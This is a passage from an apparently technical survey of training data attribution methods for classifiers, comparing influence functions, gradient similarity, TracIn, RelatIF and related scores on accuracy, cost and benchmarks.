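where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. A point that the model classifies with near certainty has almost no leverage. They tested the correction on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effects, while the corrected version followed them closely. On a sixth dataset, of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, the two versions gave similar results until they reduced the number of reviews. A strong penalty on large weights also closed the gap.

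One of their tests resembles the worked example. They added a wrongly labelled copy of a test image to a training set of trucks and automobiles, and predicted how removing it would change the model's output on the original image. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the change, and the corrected one was much closer. This test favours the correction because the training example and the query are the same image. All these models were logistic regressions on fixed features, so the results support correcting last-layer scores but provide little evidence about networks whose embeddings also change. The correction takes very little extra computation for last-layer scores, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out.

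### Changing the label instead of removing the point

Removing point 3 barely corrects the query. Changing point 3's label to +1 instead adds 2/3 × 2 to the query's output, bringing it to exactly 1. This calculation needs no leverage correction because the point stays in the training set and the Hessian does not change.

A training point with zero influence can still affect the prediction. In the same sum, point 2 has a correct label and zero influence, but its label has a weight of 1/3, so flipping it would raise the query's output to 1/3 and make the prediction correct. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves a general version of this. For squared error and logistic loss, a training point's influence on an output equals the output's response to that point's label, multiplied by the difference between the label and the model's prediction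 for that point. When the model fits the point closely, this difference shrinks and so does the influence, even if the output still depends heavily on the label.

Removal scores are therefore a poor guide to relabelling. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a small digit classifier on 2,000 images, moved between 1% and 30% of one image's label to a different class, and refitted the model from its existing parameters. They used $R^2$ to measure how well two methods predicted the resulting changes, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average change. The response to the label scored 0.92 and influence scored −0.20. Influence did poorly partly because its score is the same whichever class the label is moved to. The test covered only partial label changes, and a complete change may be harder to predict.

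Influence functions can still directly estimate the effect of changing a training label. Koh and Liang treat changing a training example as removing the old version and adding a new one, and note that this also works for labels. The estimate is the influence of the relabelled copy minus that of the original. For the query's output in the worked example, this gives exactly 4/3.

### Query signal, feature interaction and training signal

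The gradient scores in the example are all products of three numbers:

$$\underbrace{\big(f(q)-y_q\big)}_{\text{query signal}}\;\underbrace{x_q^\top M\,x_j}_{\text{feature interaction}}\;\underbrace{\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)}_{\text{training signal}}.$$

For the gradient dot product, $M$ is the identity matrix, and for the influence function it is $H^{-1}$. Embedding similarity keeps only the middle factor. After fitting, the factors are:

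| Factor | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query signal | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Feature interaction, $M=I$ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Feature interaction, $M=H^{-1}$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Training signal | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Points 1 and 3 have the same interaction with the query once the Hessian is included. Only the training signal shows that one helps and the other harms. Points 2 and 4 both score zero, point 2 because of its training signal and point 4 because of its feature interaction.

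*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* extends this form to neural networks. The query signal is the derivative of the behaviour measure with respect to the query's outputs, and the training signal is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the training example's outputs. The features are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. In the worked example, the query signal is the same for every training point, so it affects only the sign and scale of the scores. With several classes, both signals have one entry per class, and the query signal can change the ranking of training points because it determines how much each class counts. TracIn sums these products over checkpoints, using the signals and features from each checkpoint.

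Koh and Liang used the logistic regression for handwritten 1s and 7s described earlier to test what each factor contributes. They recomputed the influence of every training image on one 7 three times, once without the training signal's size, once without the inverse Hessian, and once without either. All three versions used the labels, so even the simplest used more information than plain similarity does.

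The two faults of pixel overlap had separate causes. Leaving out the size of the training signal was enough to overrate images that barely affected the model, and leaving out the inverse Hessian was enough to score every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. In logistic regression, the label alone sets the sign of the training signal, so only the inverse Hessian can make one 7 harmful to another. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. That resistance also brings point 4's score to zero in the worked example.

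Without both factors, the score was the dot product of the two images, with a sign set by their labels. If all the image vectors have the same length, finding the largest dot product is the same as finding the smallest Euclidean distance. These scores matched the full influence scores poorly. The comparison used the influence scores as the standard instead of retraining, which is a reasonable substitute for a logistic regression with many more examples than parameters.

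In neural networks, how much each factor matters depends on the task. In the tests from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* described earlier, embedding similarity needed both signals to find wrong answers, but gained almost nothing from the query signal on mislabelled photographs. A wrong label shows up in the training example's own loss, which may be why the query signal added so little.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, varied the training signal and the feature interaction separately. They attributed the model's single output, rather than the loss, to the training examples, so the query signal is constant. They removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those that lowered a test image's output most, and measured how much the output rose. Each number in the table is an average over 500 of these tests on small two-class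 networks.

| Feature interaction | Training signal | Rise on digits | Rise on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of output gradients | From the final model | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Dot product of output gradients | Summed over training | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Dot product of last-layer embeddings | Summed over training | 3.44 | 2.26 |
| Output gradients with the inverse Hessian | Summed over training | 3.66 | 3.46 |

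Summing the training signal over the run improved the results on both datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens once a network has converged, which makes its final derivatives less informative. The choice of features made almost no difference on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 last-layer embeddings did much worse than gradients from the whole network. Including the inverse Hessian added at most 0.2, within the margin of error.

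## Training examples with large gradients and how to correct for them

Influence scores and gradient dot products may rank the same few training examples at the top for several errors, even when the errors have nothing in common. Many of these examples are outliers or have wrong labels. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this overlap in *RelatIF* for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 test images, they identified the training image that influence functions ranked as most helpful. Only 2,704 different training images appeared, and the model gave their recorded labels an average probability of 0.168. The overlap was similar for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,279 different images.

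They also trained a network to guess which language a surname comes from, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six training names with the most helpful influence were all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai". These names have little in common with "Vasyukov".

### Why long gradients win

As with embeddings, the dot product of two gradients grows with their lengths:

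$$g\cdot g_j=\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert\cos(g,g_j).$$

The query's gradient $g$ is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the length of the training gradient $g_j$ times the cosine of the angle between $g_j$ and $g$. If $g$ has length 1, a training gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8, while one of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.

Differences in length can be much larger than this. At the output layer, the gradient's length is the length of the embedding times the length of $p-e_y$, the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.99 and a single other class 0.01, $p-e_y$ has a length of about 0.014. If another example is mislabelled and the model gives its label 0.01 and the other class 0.99, the length is about 1.4, or 99 times as much. If the two embeddings are equally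 long, the mislabelled example outranks the first one whenever its gradient's cosine with the query's gradient exceeds about 0.01, even if the first one's gradient is perfectly aligned with the query's. A cosine that small can easily arise by chance, with either sign, so the same example may rank as very helpful for one query and very harmful for another.

Influence functions have the same problem, because they are dot products of the vectors $H^{-1/2}g$ and $H^{-1/2}g_j$. The squared length of the second vector is the training example's self-influence. It can be large because the model fits the example badly, or because the example's gradient lies along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat.

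### Counting how often each example appears

To check for this problem, one can score a few hundred queries from different classes and count how often each training example reaches the top ten, with separate counts for helpful and harmful examples. With 1,000 queries and 50,000 training examples, the average count is 0.2, so an example that appears in hundreds of lists reveals little about any one query. But if those queries all involve the same error, such as photographs of cats classified as dogs, the example may be a common cause.

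*A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) uses the same count for nearest-neighbour searches and summarises it by its skewness, which is high when a few examples take most of the places in the neighbour lists. Embedding similarity needs this check too, because in high-dimensional data some points are neighbours of unusually many others and some are never neighbours at all. *scikit-hubness* (2019) explains this problem and presents a software library for it.

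A training example can also have a high count because its gradient points in a direction shared by all the queries, which makes it rank high for all of them even after correcting for gradient length. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) studied training examples that strongly influenced the outputs of music-generating models in general. Their influence had little to do with the length of their gradients, with rank correlations of at most 0.18 for every method except TracIn. For TracIn, the correlation with length was about 0.3 in two models, but the correlation with how closely a training gradient followed the average direction of the output gradients was 0.90 and 0.85. It is unclear whether the same is true of classifiers, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the count after applying any correction.

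### Limiting the change to the model

The simplest correction is *gradient cosine*, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. Akyürek and colleagues applied it at each checkpoint when they used TracIn to trace facts in a language model. Without it, their mean reciprocal rank, a retrieval score out of 100, fell by about 33 points with checkpoints from pretraining and by about 3 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, which was within the margin of error. LESS, the method for Adam mentioned earlier, also uses the cosine. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this keeps a training answer's length from dominating the ranking through its effect on gradient size.

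Barshan and colleagues reach a similar correction by limiting how much the model may change. Their method, *relative influence* or RelatIF, looks for the training example that can change the query's loss most when its weight changes, provided that the parameters move no further than a small distance $\delta$:

$$\max_{j}\,\max_{\epsilon}\;\big|L(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)-L(z;\hat\theta)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\rVert\le\delta .$$

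To first order, an extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_j$ changes the query's loss by $|\epsilon\,I(z_j,z)|$ and moves the parameters by $|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}g_j\rVert$. The largest permitted weight is therefore $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_j\rVert$. Because $\delta$ is the same for every example, it does not affect the ranking, and the score is

$$\frac{I(z_j,z)}{\lVert H^{-1}g_j\rVert}.$$

A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead. It requires

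$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L(z';\hat\theta_\epsilon)-L(z';\hat\theta))^2\big]\le\delta^2,$$

where $z'$ is a training input with a label drawn from the model's own predictions. This leads to the score $I(z_j,z)/\sqrt{I(z_j,z_j)}$, which divides by the square root of the example's self-influence.

The two versions can give different scores. In the earlier two-parameter model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, examples A and B had influence scores of 1 and 10. B moves the parameters ten times as far as A, so the first version gives both a score of 1. But B moves them in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so it changes the predictions no more than A does. The second version therefore leaves the scores at 1 and 10. In Barshan and colleagues' experiments, however, the two versions selected similar examples.

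For the 10,000 test digits, RelatIF's top choices included between 8,582 and 8,776 different training images, depending on the version. The model gave these images' labels an average probability above 0.92. For "Vasyukov", the list now contained names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov". RelatIF also gave a plausible explanation of why the CIFAR-10 network had classified a red truck as a car. The training images that most supported this answer were red cars of a similar shade and shape. Barshan and colleagues did not remove these images to see whether the prediction changed.

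For each of 100 test images, the digit model was retrained without the top-ranked training image. The test image's loss changed by 0.0106 on average for influence functions and by about 0.0085 for RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. But removing the image ranked first by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing RelatIF's, and changed the losses on the training set by more than ten times as much. The outliers at the top of an influence ranking can therefore affect the test image's loss, even though they also affect many other predictions.

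RelatIF needs an inverse-Hessian-vector product for every training example, not just one per query. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) avoids the extra products by scaling each gradient to length 1 before computing the influence score. Another approach is to leave out the Hessian, in which case RelatIF gives the same ranking as gradient cosine, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out. In that paper's tests, influence functions often returned outliers, while gradient cosine returned training images that looked like the query.

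Another remedy is to filter out misclassified training examples, as Pruthi and colleagues did on ImageNet and for a model that sorted 560,000 Wikipedia entries into 14 categories. For an entry about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, the most harmful remaining examples were about artists with links to politics, including a Polish poet who was also a politician and an Irish musician whose father was one. These examples suggest that the training data link politicians with artists.

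### What each correction discards

| Correction | Score of training example $z_j$ | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | $g\cdot g_j\,/\,(\lVert g\rVert\lVert g_j\rVert)$ | How strongly the example pulls on the model |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | $I(z_j,z)\,/\,\lVert H^{-1}g_j\rVert$ | How far the example moves the parameters |
| RelatIF, limit on predictions | $I(z_j,z)\,/\,\sqrt{I(z_j,z_j)}$ | How much the example changes predictions overall |
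| Scaling gradients to length 1 | $g^\top H^{-1}g_j\,/\,(\lVert g\rVert\lVert g_j\rVert)$ | How strongly the example pulls on the model |
| Filtering | Unchanged | Every misclassified training example |

A normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. Two examples whose gradients point the same way have the same cosine, even if one gradient is 1,000 times as long as the other. In the worked example with four training points, the model fits point 2 exactly, so that point's gradient is zero and its cosine is undefined. If the model's output for point 2 were even slightly off, the cosine would be 0.447 or −0.447, depending on the direction of the error. An example that the model has almost learned can therefore get a high score even though its gradient hardly affects the model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* argues that existing methods often overemphasise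 gradient size, but warns against treating it as unimportant.

Normalising also gives every training example the same self-influence score, because the cosine of a vector with itself is always 1. Deng and colleagues point out that self-influence computed with gradient cosine therefore finds mislabelled examples no better than guessing.

Filtering has the opposite fault, because it can remove the cause of the error. The filter removes every training example that the model misclassifies, including any whose wrong label the model has not fitted. Pruthi and colleagues' text model classified 95.5% of its training data correctly, so the filter removed about 25,000 examples. But in a network that has memorised nearly all its labels, the filter removes almost nothing.

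It can help to rank training examples both with and without normalising their gradients. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) compared the two rankings on handwritten digits, some of which had been deliberately mislabelled. For a query image of a 5, the top three helpful images with normalised gradients were 5s in a similar style. Without normalisation, an image falsely labelled as a 5 could also rank near the top. The normalised ranking is better for seeing what the query resembles, but the unnormalised one is more useful for finding bad data. Barshan and colleagues also suggest that someone debugging a model may want both.

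### Three tests of fourteen scores

The best-known argument for gradient cosine comes from Hanawa and colleagues, who compared 14 ways of scoring training examples. Nine applied Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product to the raw inputs, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers together. The other five were influence functions, RelatIF (the version that limits predictions), the gradient dot product, gradient cosine and the Fisher kernel, which is related to influence functions.

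They used six datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, questions sorted by type, news articles sorted by topic, and two tables of measurements. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, plus a larger network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10. For each model they repeated the tests ten times, with 500 test inputs each time. The tests were:

- *Model randomisation*: they compared the scores from the trained model with those from a model with random parameters. The rank correlation should be near zero, since otherwise the scores hardly depend on what the model has learned.
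- *Identical class*: the top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the test input.
- *Identical subclass*: they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained the model to tell those apart. If a picture of a cat is now simply in class A, the top-ranked example should still be a cat and not another member of class A.

The table gives the average share of test inputs that passed the last two tests.

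| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last-layer Euclidean distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| All-layer cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| RelatIF | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
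| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine and attribute the low scores of the dot-product methods to vector length. Very few CIFAR-10 training images had extremely long gradient vectors, but influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected almost only these images, whatever the class of the test image.

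Gradient length does not explain all the failures. Normalising the influence function, which turns it into RelatIF, raised its class score from 0.24 to 1.00 for the network trained on news articles. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the score rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, and a random choice among the ten classes would score about 0.10. Something else must have been wrong for that network, possibly the estimate of the inverse Hessian.

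### How far the tests support gradient cosine

The identical class test favours gradients because they contain the answer. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine is the product of two cosines:

$$\cos(p-e_y,\;p'-e_{y'})\,\cos(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the input, and primes mark the training example. Because the test uses the query's predicted label, the first cosine can be negative only if the training example is from a class other than the predicted one.

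The model gave the earlier photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for fox. Suppose two training images have the same embedding direction as this photograph, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 for its own label and 0.05 for each other class. At the output layer, gradient cosine gives the image labelled "dog" a score of 0.99 and the one labelled "cat" a score of −0.40, while embedding cosine gives both the same score. A method that picked a random training example from the predicted class would get a perfect score on a test of whether the selected example belongs to that class, but it would reveal nothing about what caused the prediction.

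The subclass test is fairer, since all the subclasses within a merged class share one label. Hanawa and colleagues found that the first cosine alone did no better than chance on it, so the rest of the gradient must carry useful information. The averages in the table are not quite comparable, because gradient cosine's includes the logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so are left out of the embedding averages. On the seven neural networks alone, gradient cosine averages 0.72 and all-layer cosine 0.74. On MobileNetV2, all-layer cosine is clearly better, at 0.71 against 0.54. However, all-layer cosine failed the randomisation test, because on some datasets it gave much the same ranking for a random network as for a trained one. Last-layer cosine passed that test, but it averaged 0.63 on the neural networks, against 0.72 for gradient cosine.

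This test also used only correctly classified inputs, because when a prediction is wrong, the predicted merged class may not contain the input's true subclass. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about tracing wrong predictions.

Neither test measures whether a training example caused the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues describe them as minimum requirements for an explanation that users will find plausible. In Koh and Liang's experiment with dogs and fish, influence functions scored some dog images among the most helpful training images for classifying a fish. If those scores were right, a correct attribution could fail the identical class test. Gradient cosine is a good choice for finding training examples that resemble the query and share its predicted label, but Hanawa and colleagues' study does not show that those examples produced the prediction. Showing that would require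 comparing the scores with the effects of retraining.

### Whether shown examples help people judge errors

A plausible list of training examples can also make a wrong prediction seem more correct. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments for *Play MNIST For Me!* in which 349 people rated a digit classifier's predictions from 1 (strongly disagree that the prediction is correct) to 5 (strongly agree). Some participants saw the three nearest training images with each prediction, and the others saw three unrelated digits with their labels. When the network misclassified a 6 as a 0, for example, the nearest images might be 0s that looked like 6s.

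The nearest images raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Trust in the system and ratings of right answers hardly changed. The effect is small, and most people still recognised the errors, but it agrees with an earlier study by the same group. The participants could read the digits for themselves, and *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) notes that the earlier study also used familiar numerals, so that study provides no evidence about images that people cannot easily judge.

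*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) showed people 24 misclassified photographs, each with its nearest training image. For half of them, a box marked the region the explanation treated as relevant. On ambiguous images, the box raised the average correctness rating from 2.83 to 3.04. It therefore made these wrong answers more convincing, which may not help someone looking for errors.

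Neighbours seem to help people predict when a classifier will fail. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) found that people were better at predicting whether an accurate image classifier would label an image correctly when they could see the image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. But there were signs that the neighbours also changed some people's own classifications of the images.

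The choice of neighbours may also matter. In *PCNN* (2023), people accepted or rejected a classifier's answer after seeing five training images, either all from the predicted class or each from a different probable class. The paper reports that people were more accurate when they saw examples from several probable classes. This makes sense, because examples from the predicted class alone only show why the answer might be right. Someone reviewing an error could place the top examples for the true label beside those for the predicted one.

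All these studies used nearest neighbours, so they do not show whether people judge errors better with gradient cosine, RelatIF or an uncorrected influence ranking. In 2020, Barshan and colleagues called for a large user study of that question.

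## Cost and accuracy of the methods compared

Storage and computing time often decide which scores someone can try. Take a training set of 50,000 images and a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, and store each number in 4 bytes:

| What to store | How many numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of length 512 | 50,000 × 512 | 0.1 GB |
| Kronecker factors for EK-FAC | About 94 million | 0.4 GB |
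| Gradients projected to 4,096 numbers | 50,000 × 4,096 | 0.8 GB per checkpoint |
| Full gradients | 50,000 × 11.2 million | 2.2 TB per checkpoint |
| Explicit Hessian | 11.2 million × 11.2 million | 500 TB |

The first three fit easily on a laptop. However, a dense random matrix that projects 11.2 million numbers down to 4,096 has 46 billion entries, or 184 GB, so programs generate it in pieces or give it a simpler structure. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) uses two small random matrices per layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and never forms the large one.

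A program can recompute full gradients for each query instead of storing them. At one checkpoint, this takes roughly as much computation as one training pass through the data. For a network trained for 40 passes, tracing a single error therefore takes about a fortieth of the computation used in the original training. With thousands of errors to trace, it is better to compute projected gradients once and search them.

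In the next table, $C$ is the number of checkpoints, $M$ the number of models that TRAK trains, and $N$ the number of network versions that the Bayesian method samples.

| Method | Work before the first query | Work per query | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | One forward pass over the data | One forward pass on the query, then a search | Final model, training inputs |
| Gradient dot product, projected | One gradient per training example | One gradient, then a search | Final model, training inputs and labels |
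| TracIn, projected | $C$ gradients per training example | $C$ gradients, then a search | The same, plus checkpoints and learning rates |
| Influence function with LiSSA | Only tuning | Hundreds to many thousands of Hessian steps, then one gradient per training example | Final model, training inputs and labels |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Two passes over the data | One gradient for the query and one per training example | The same; linear and convolutional layers only |
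| SOURCE | $C$ times as much as EK-FAC | $C$ times as many training gradients as EK-FAC | Checkpoints, learning rates, number of steps |
| TRAK | $M$ training runs, then one gradient per training example for each model | $M$ gradients, then a search | The whole training procedure |
| Bayesian influence | Only tuning | $N$ forward passes over the data, which all queries can share | Final model, training inputs and labels |
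| Leave-one-out retraining | 50,000 training runs | 50,000 forward passes | The whole training procedure |

The amount of computation LiSSA needs depends largely on the damping, which people usually choose for stability or accuracy. By Klochkov and Liu's rule, LiSSA on ResNet-18 needs less than a third of one pass through the data at a damping of 5, but about 108 passes at a damping of 0.01, which is more than many networks need for training.

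Published comparisons can overstate how much computation influence functions need. *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists the work for one query as one gradient per checkpoint for TracIn and $n^2$ gradients for influence functions, where $n$ is the number of training examples. That would be 2.5 billion gradients for 50,000 examples. This much computation is unnecessary because the same inverse-Hessian-vector product can be reused for every training example. The TracIn figure also seems to leave out the gradients of the training examples.

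Zhang and colleagues also computed the product once and reused it. Their main difficulty was getting a stable answer. They used the last layers of a large text classifier, about 12 million parameters, and the plain sampling method made the product explode. To fix this, they limited the size of the gradients, shrank the running estimate slightly at each step and stopped once its length settled. These changes let the calculation finish, but they also alter the quantity it estimates.

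Which method is faster can depend on the size of the model. On a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters, Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC about five times as fast as their Bayesian influence functions. On the largest language models they timed, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC. That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because EK-FAC first had to fit its factors to a million texts and then scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries. The gap would shrink with more queries, because the factors are fitted only once.

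Developers can record projected gradients while a model trains, since training already computes most of what they require. Nautival did this while fine-tuning a language model with 1 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. Recording the gradients and the statistics for a K-FAC correction lengthened training by 2.6%, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The overhead could be much larger when all of a network's parameters are trained, because there are far more gradients to record.

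### What each accuracy test measures

Correlation with leave-one-out retraining tests the definition of influence directly, but in neural networks, random variation between training runs usually outweighs the effect of removing one example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which introduced SOURCE, tested how well five methods predicted the effect of removing different shares of the data. The correlation dropped sharply for every method when only one example was removed.

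The linear datamodeling score, introduced earlier, changes much more of the data at once. For random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data and a measure $B$ for which higher is better, such as the margin, the score for a query $z$ is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}[B(z;\theta(S_i))]\big\}_{i=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\sum_{z_j\in S_i}I(z_j,z)\Big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, and the expectation averages over training runs on the same subset. The SOURCE benchmark used 100 subsets with 5 to 100 training runs on each, or 500 to 10,000 runs per task. All queries and methods can share these runs.

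Even perfect attribution scores cannot reach a correlation of 1 with the measured outputs if those outputs are still noisy after averaging over training runs. For the median CIFAR-10 image in the experiment by Vary and colleagues, chance caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of training half. Perfect scores would therefore reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{1/4.43}=0.48$ with one run per subset, 0.77 with 5 runs and 0.92 with 20. A correlation of 0.4 can be excellent or mediocre, depending on how many runs the researchers averaged.

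The linear datamodeling score also depends little on the top of the ranking. Someone tracing an error might read the first 20 of 50,000 training examples. A subset of half the data contains 25,000 examples, and their summed attribution scores can predict the model's output well even if those 20 are in the wrong order or do not belong at the top.

Removing a method's top-ranked training examples and retraining tests those rankings directly, but each query and each method needs its own training runs. For the SOURCE benchmark, Bae and colleagues chose 100 test examples that the original models classified correctly. For each one, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained, and checked whether the prediction became wrong. A test of error tracing would instead remove the most harmful examples for a misclassified query and check whether the prediction becomes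 right, with random removal as a control. The benchmark does not include this test.

Zhang and colleagues describe a coarser variant that sums each training example's scores over all test examples, removes the training examples with the highest totals and measures how much test accuracy drops. This finds training examples that affect the model's accuracy overall, which may not be the ones that caused a particular error.

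Researchers can test a method without retraining by planting errors in the training data, so that they know which examples it should find. They change some labels or insert harmful examples, then count how many appear near the top of the method's ranking. According to the paper on SOURCE, it is unclear whether a method that predicts the results of retraining more accurately will also do better at such tasks.

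Tests of plausibility, such as those by Hanawa and colleagues, do not measure whether training examples caused a prediction. Zhang and colleagues propose one such test, semantic agreement, which compares the embeddings of text passages in the query with those in the top-ranked training examples. Their gradient method did better than influence functions and TracIn on this test. But a search for the nearest passages in the same embedding space would always get the best possible result, regardless of what caused the prediction.

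### Wrong labels on CIFAR-10

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compares all three families on the same mislabelled photographs. The researchers gave 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels at random and trained a ResNet-18 on them for 40 passes. They then ranked the training images by how much each was estimated to harm predictions on 5,000 other images with trusted labels.

The table gives the *average precision*, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one. It also gives the share of wrong labels among the first 10% of images. The last column is the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers removed that 10% and retrained. All figures are averages over three training runs.

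| Method | Behaviour measure | Average precision | Wrong labels in first 10% | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.198 | 20% | −1.67 |
| Embedding similarity | – | 0.216 | 22% | −2.70 |
| Gradient dot product | Loss | 0.401 | 51% | +0.62 |
| | True-class logit | 0.345 | 39% | −0.45 |
| | Hard margin | 0.402 | 51% | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.06 |
| | True-class logit | 0.602 | 83% | +3.20 |
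| | Hard margin | 0.468 | 70% | +2.23 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | +1.40 |
| | True-class logit | 0.421 | 49% | +0.11 |
| | Hard margin | 0.587 | 78% | +2.21 |

Influence functions score far higher than TracIn when both use the loss, and the result reverses when both use the logit. When each method uses its best measure, their scores are almost the same, at 0.587 and 0.602. Switching TracIn from the loss to the logit changed its score by far more than the gap between the two methods.

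TracIn with the loss also shows why a single metric can be misleading. It ranked a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one only 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, yet 69% of the images in the top 5% of its ranking had wrong labels. Many other wrong labels must therefore be near the bottom of the ranking, where TracIn scores them as helpful.

The gradient dot product, the simplest gradient method, may be enough for someone who will inspect only a few hundred images. With the true-class logit, 99.5% of its 450 top-ranked images were mislabelled, the same as for LiSSA and slightly more than for TracIn. It fell behind only further down the ranking.

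The changes in accuracy are harder to interpret because removing 450 random images lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, more than removing 4,500 did. Losing 1% of the data can hardly have that large an effect, so the figures probably include chance variation or some difference between the original and the repeated training runs. It seems safer to compare each method with random removal than with the original accuracy. Relative to random removal, TracIn with the logit gained about 4.9 points and influence functions with the hard margin about 3.9, while embedding similarity lost 1 point.

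Embedding similarity did badly partly because this version ignored the training labels. Weighting each image's similarity by its training signal raised the average precision from 0.218 to 0.337, still well below TracIn's best result. The result for plain similarity is not a reason to avoid a nearest-neighbour search that uses labels, which worked well for Rajani and colleagues.

The near tie between TracIn and influence functions did not hold for other networks with the same share of wrong labels. The next table gives each method's average precision with its best behaviour measure.

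| Network | Embedding similarity | Gradient dot product | TracIn | Influence function (LiSSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.216 | 0.402 | 0.602 | 0.587 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.746 | 0.421 |
| VGG-19 | 0.369 | 0.308 | 0.801 | 0.307 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.647 | 0.237 |

On VGG-19, even embedding similarity beat LiSSA. The researchers trained the other three networks for 100 passes instead of 40, so those networks had more time to memorise the wrong labels. As in the test by Pruthi and colleagues, TracIn's use of earlier checkpoints probably explains much of its lead, although the networks also differed in other ways.

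LiSSA's settings, 50 steps and a damping of 0.05, may also have hurt its results. Stopping after so few steps acts like extra damping. If the curvature was close to Klochkov and Liu's estimate for ResNet-18, the extra damping would be about 5, or 100 times the stated value. The scores covered only the last layers, so the true figure could be much smaller. A method such as ASTRA, which solves the same problem more accurately, might have done better.

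The experiment measures how well each method cleans a dataset. The scores combine evidence from 5,000 trusted images, but someone explaining one misclassified photograph has only that photograph as a query. Only a few of the 9,000 wrong labels may have contributed to that error.

### Benchmarks based on retraining

Bae and colleagues benchmarked SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. They compared it with embedding similarity, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions computed with EK-FAC, and used the margin as the behaviour measure for all classifiers. With a single training run per method, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score on every task. Averaging over ten runs helped TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE most. SOURCE then lost its lead on CIFAR-10, but it still did best there when they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained.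 Because Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Influence functions predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn did for networks trained almost to convergence. Bae and colleagues then trained two networks for only three passes over data in which 30% of the labels or target values were corrupted, and TracIn did better on both.

A formula from the derivation of SOURCE explains the reversal. Suppose a training example pushes steadily along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ for $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. If the curvature stays constant, the part of the push that survives to the end of training is proportional to

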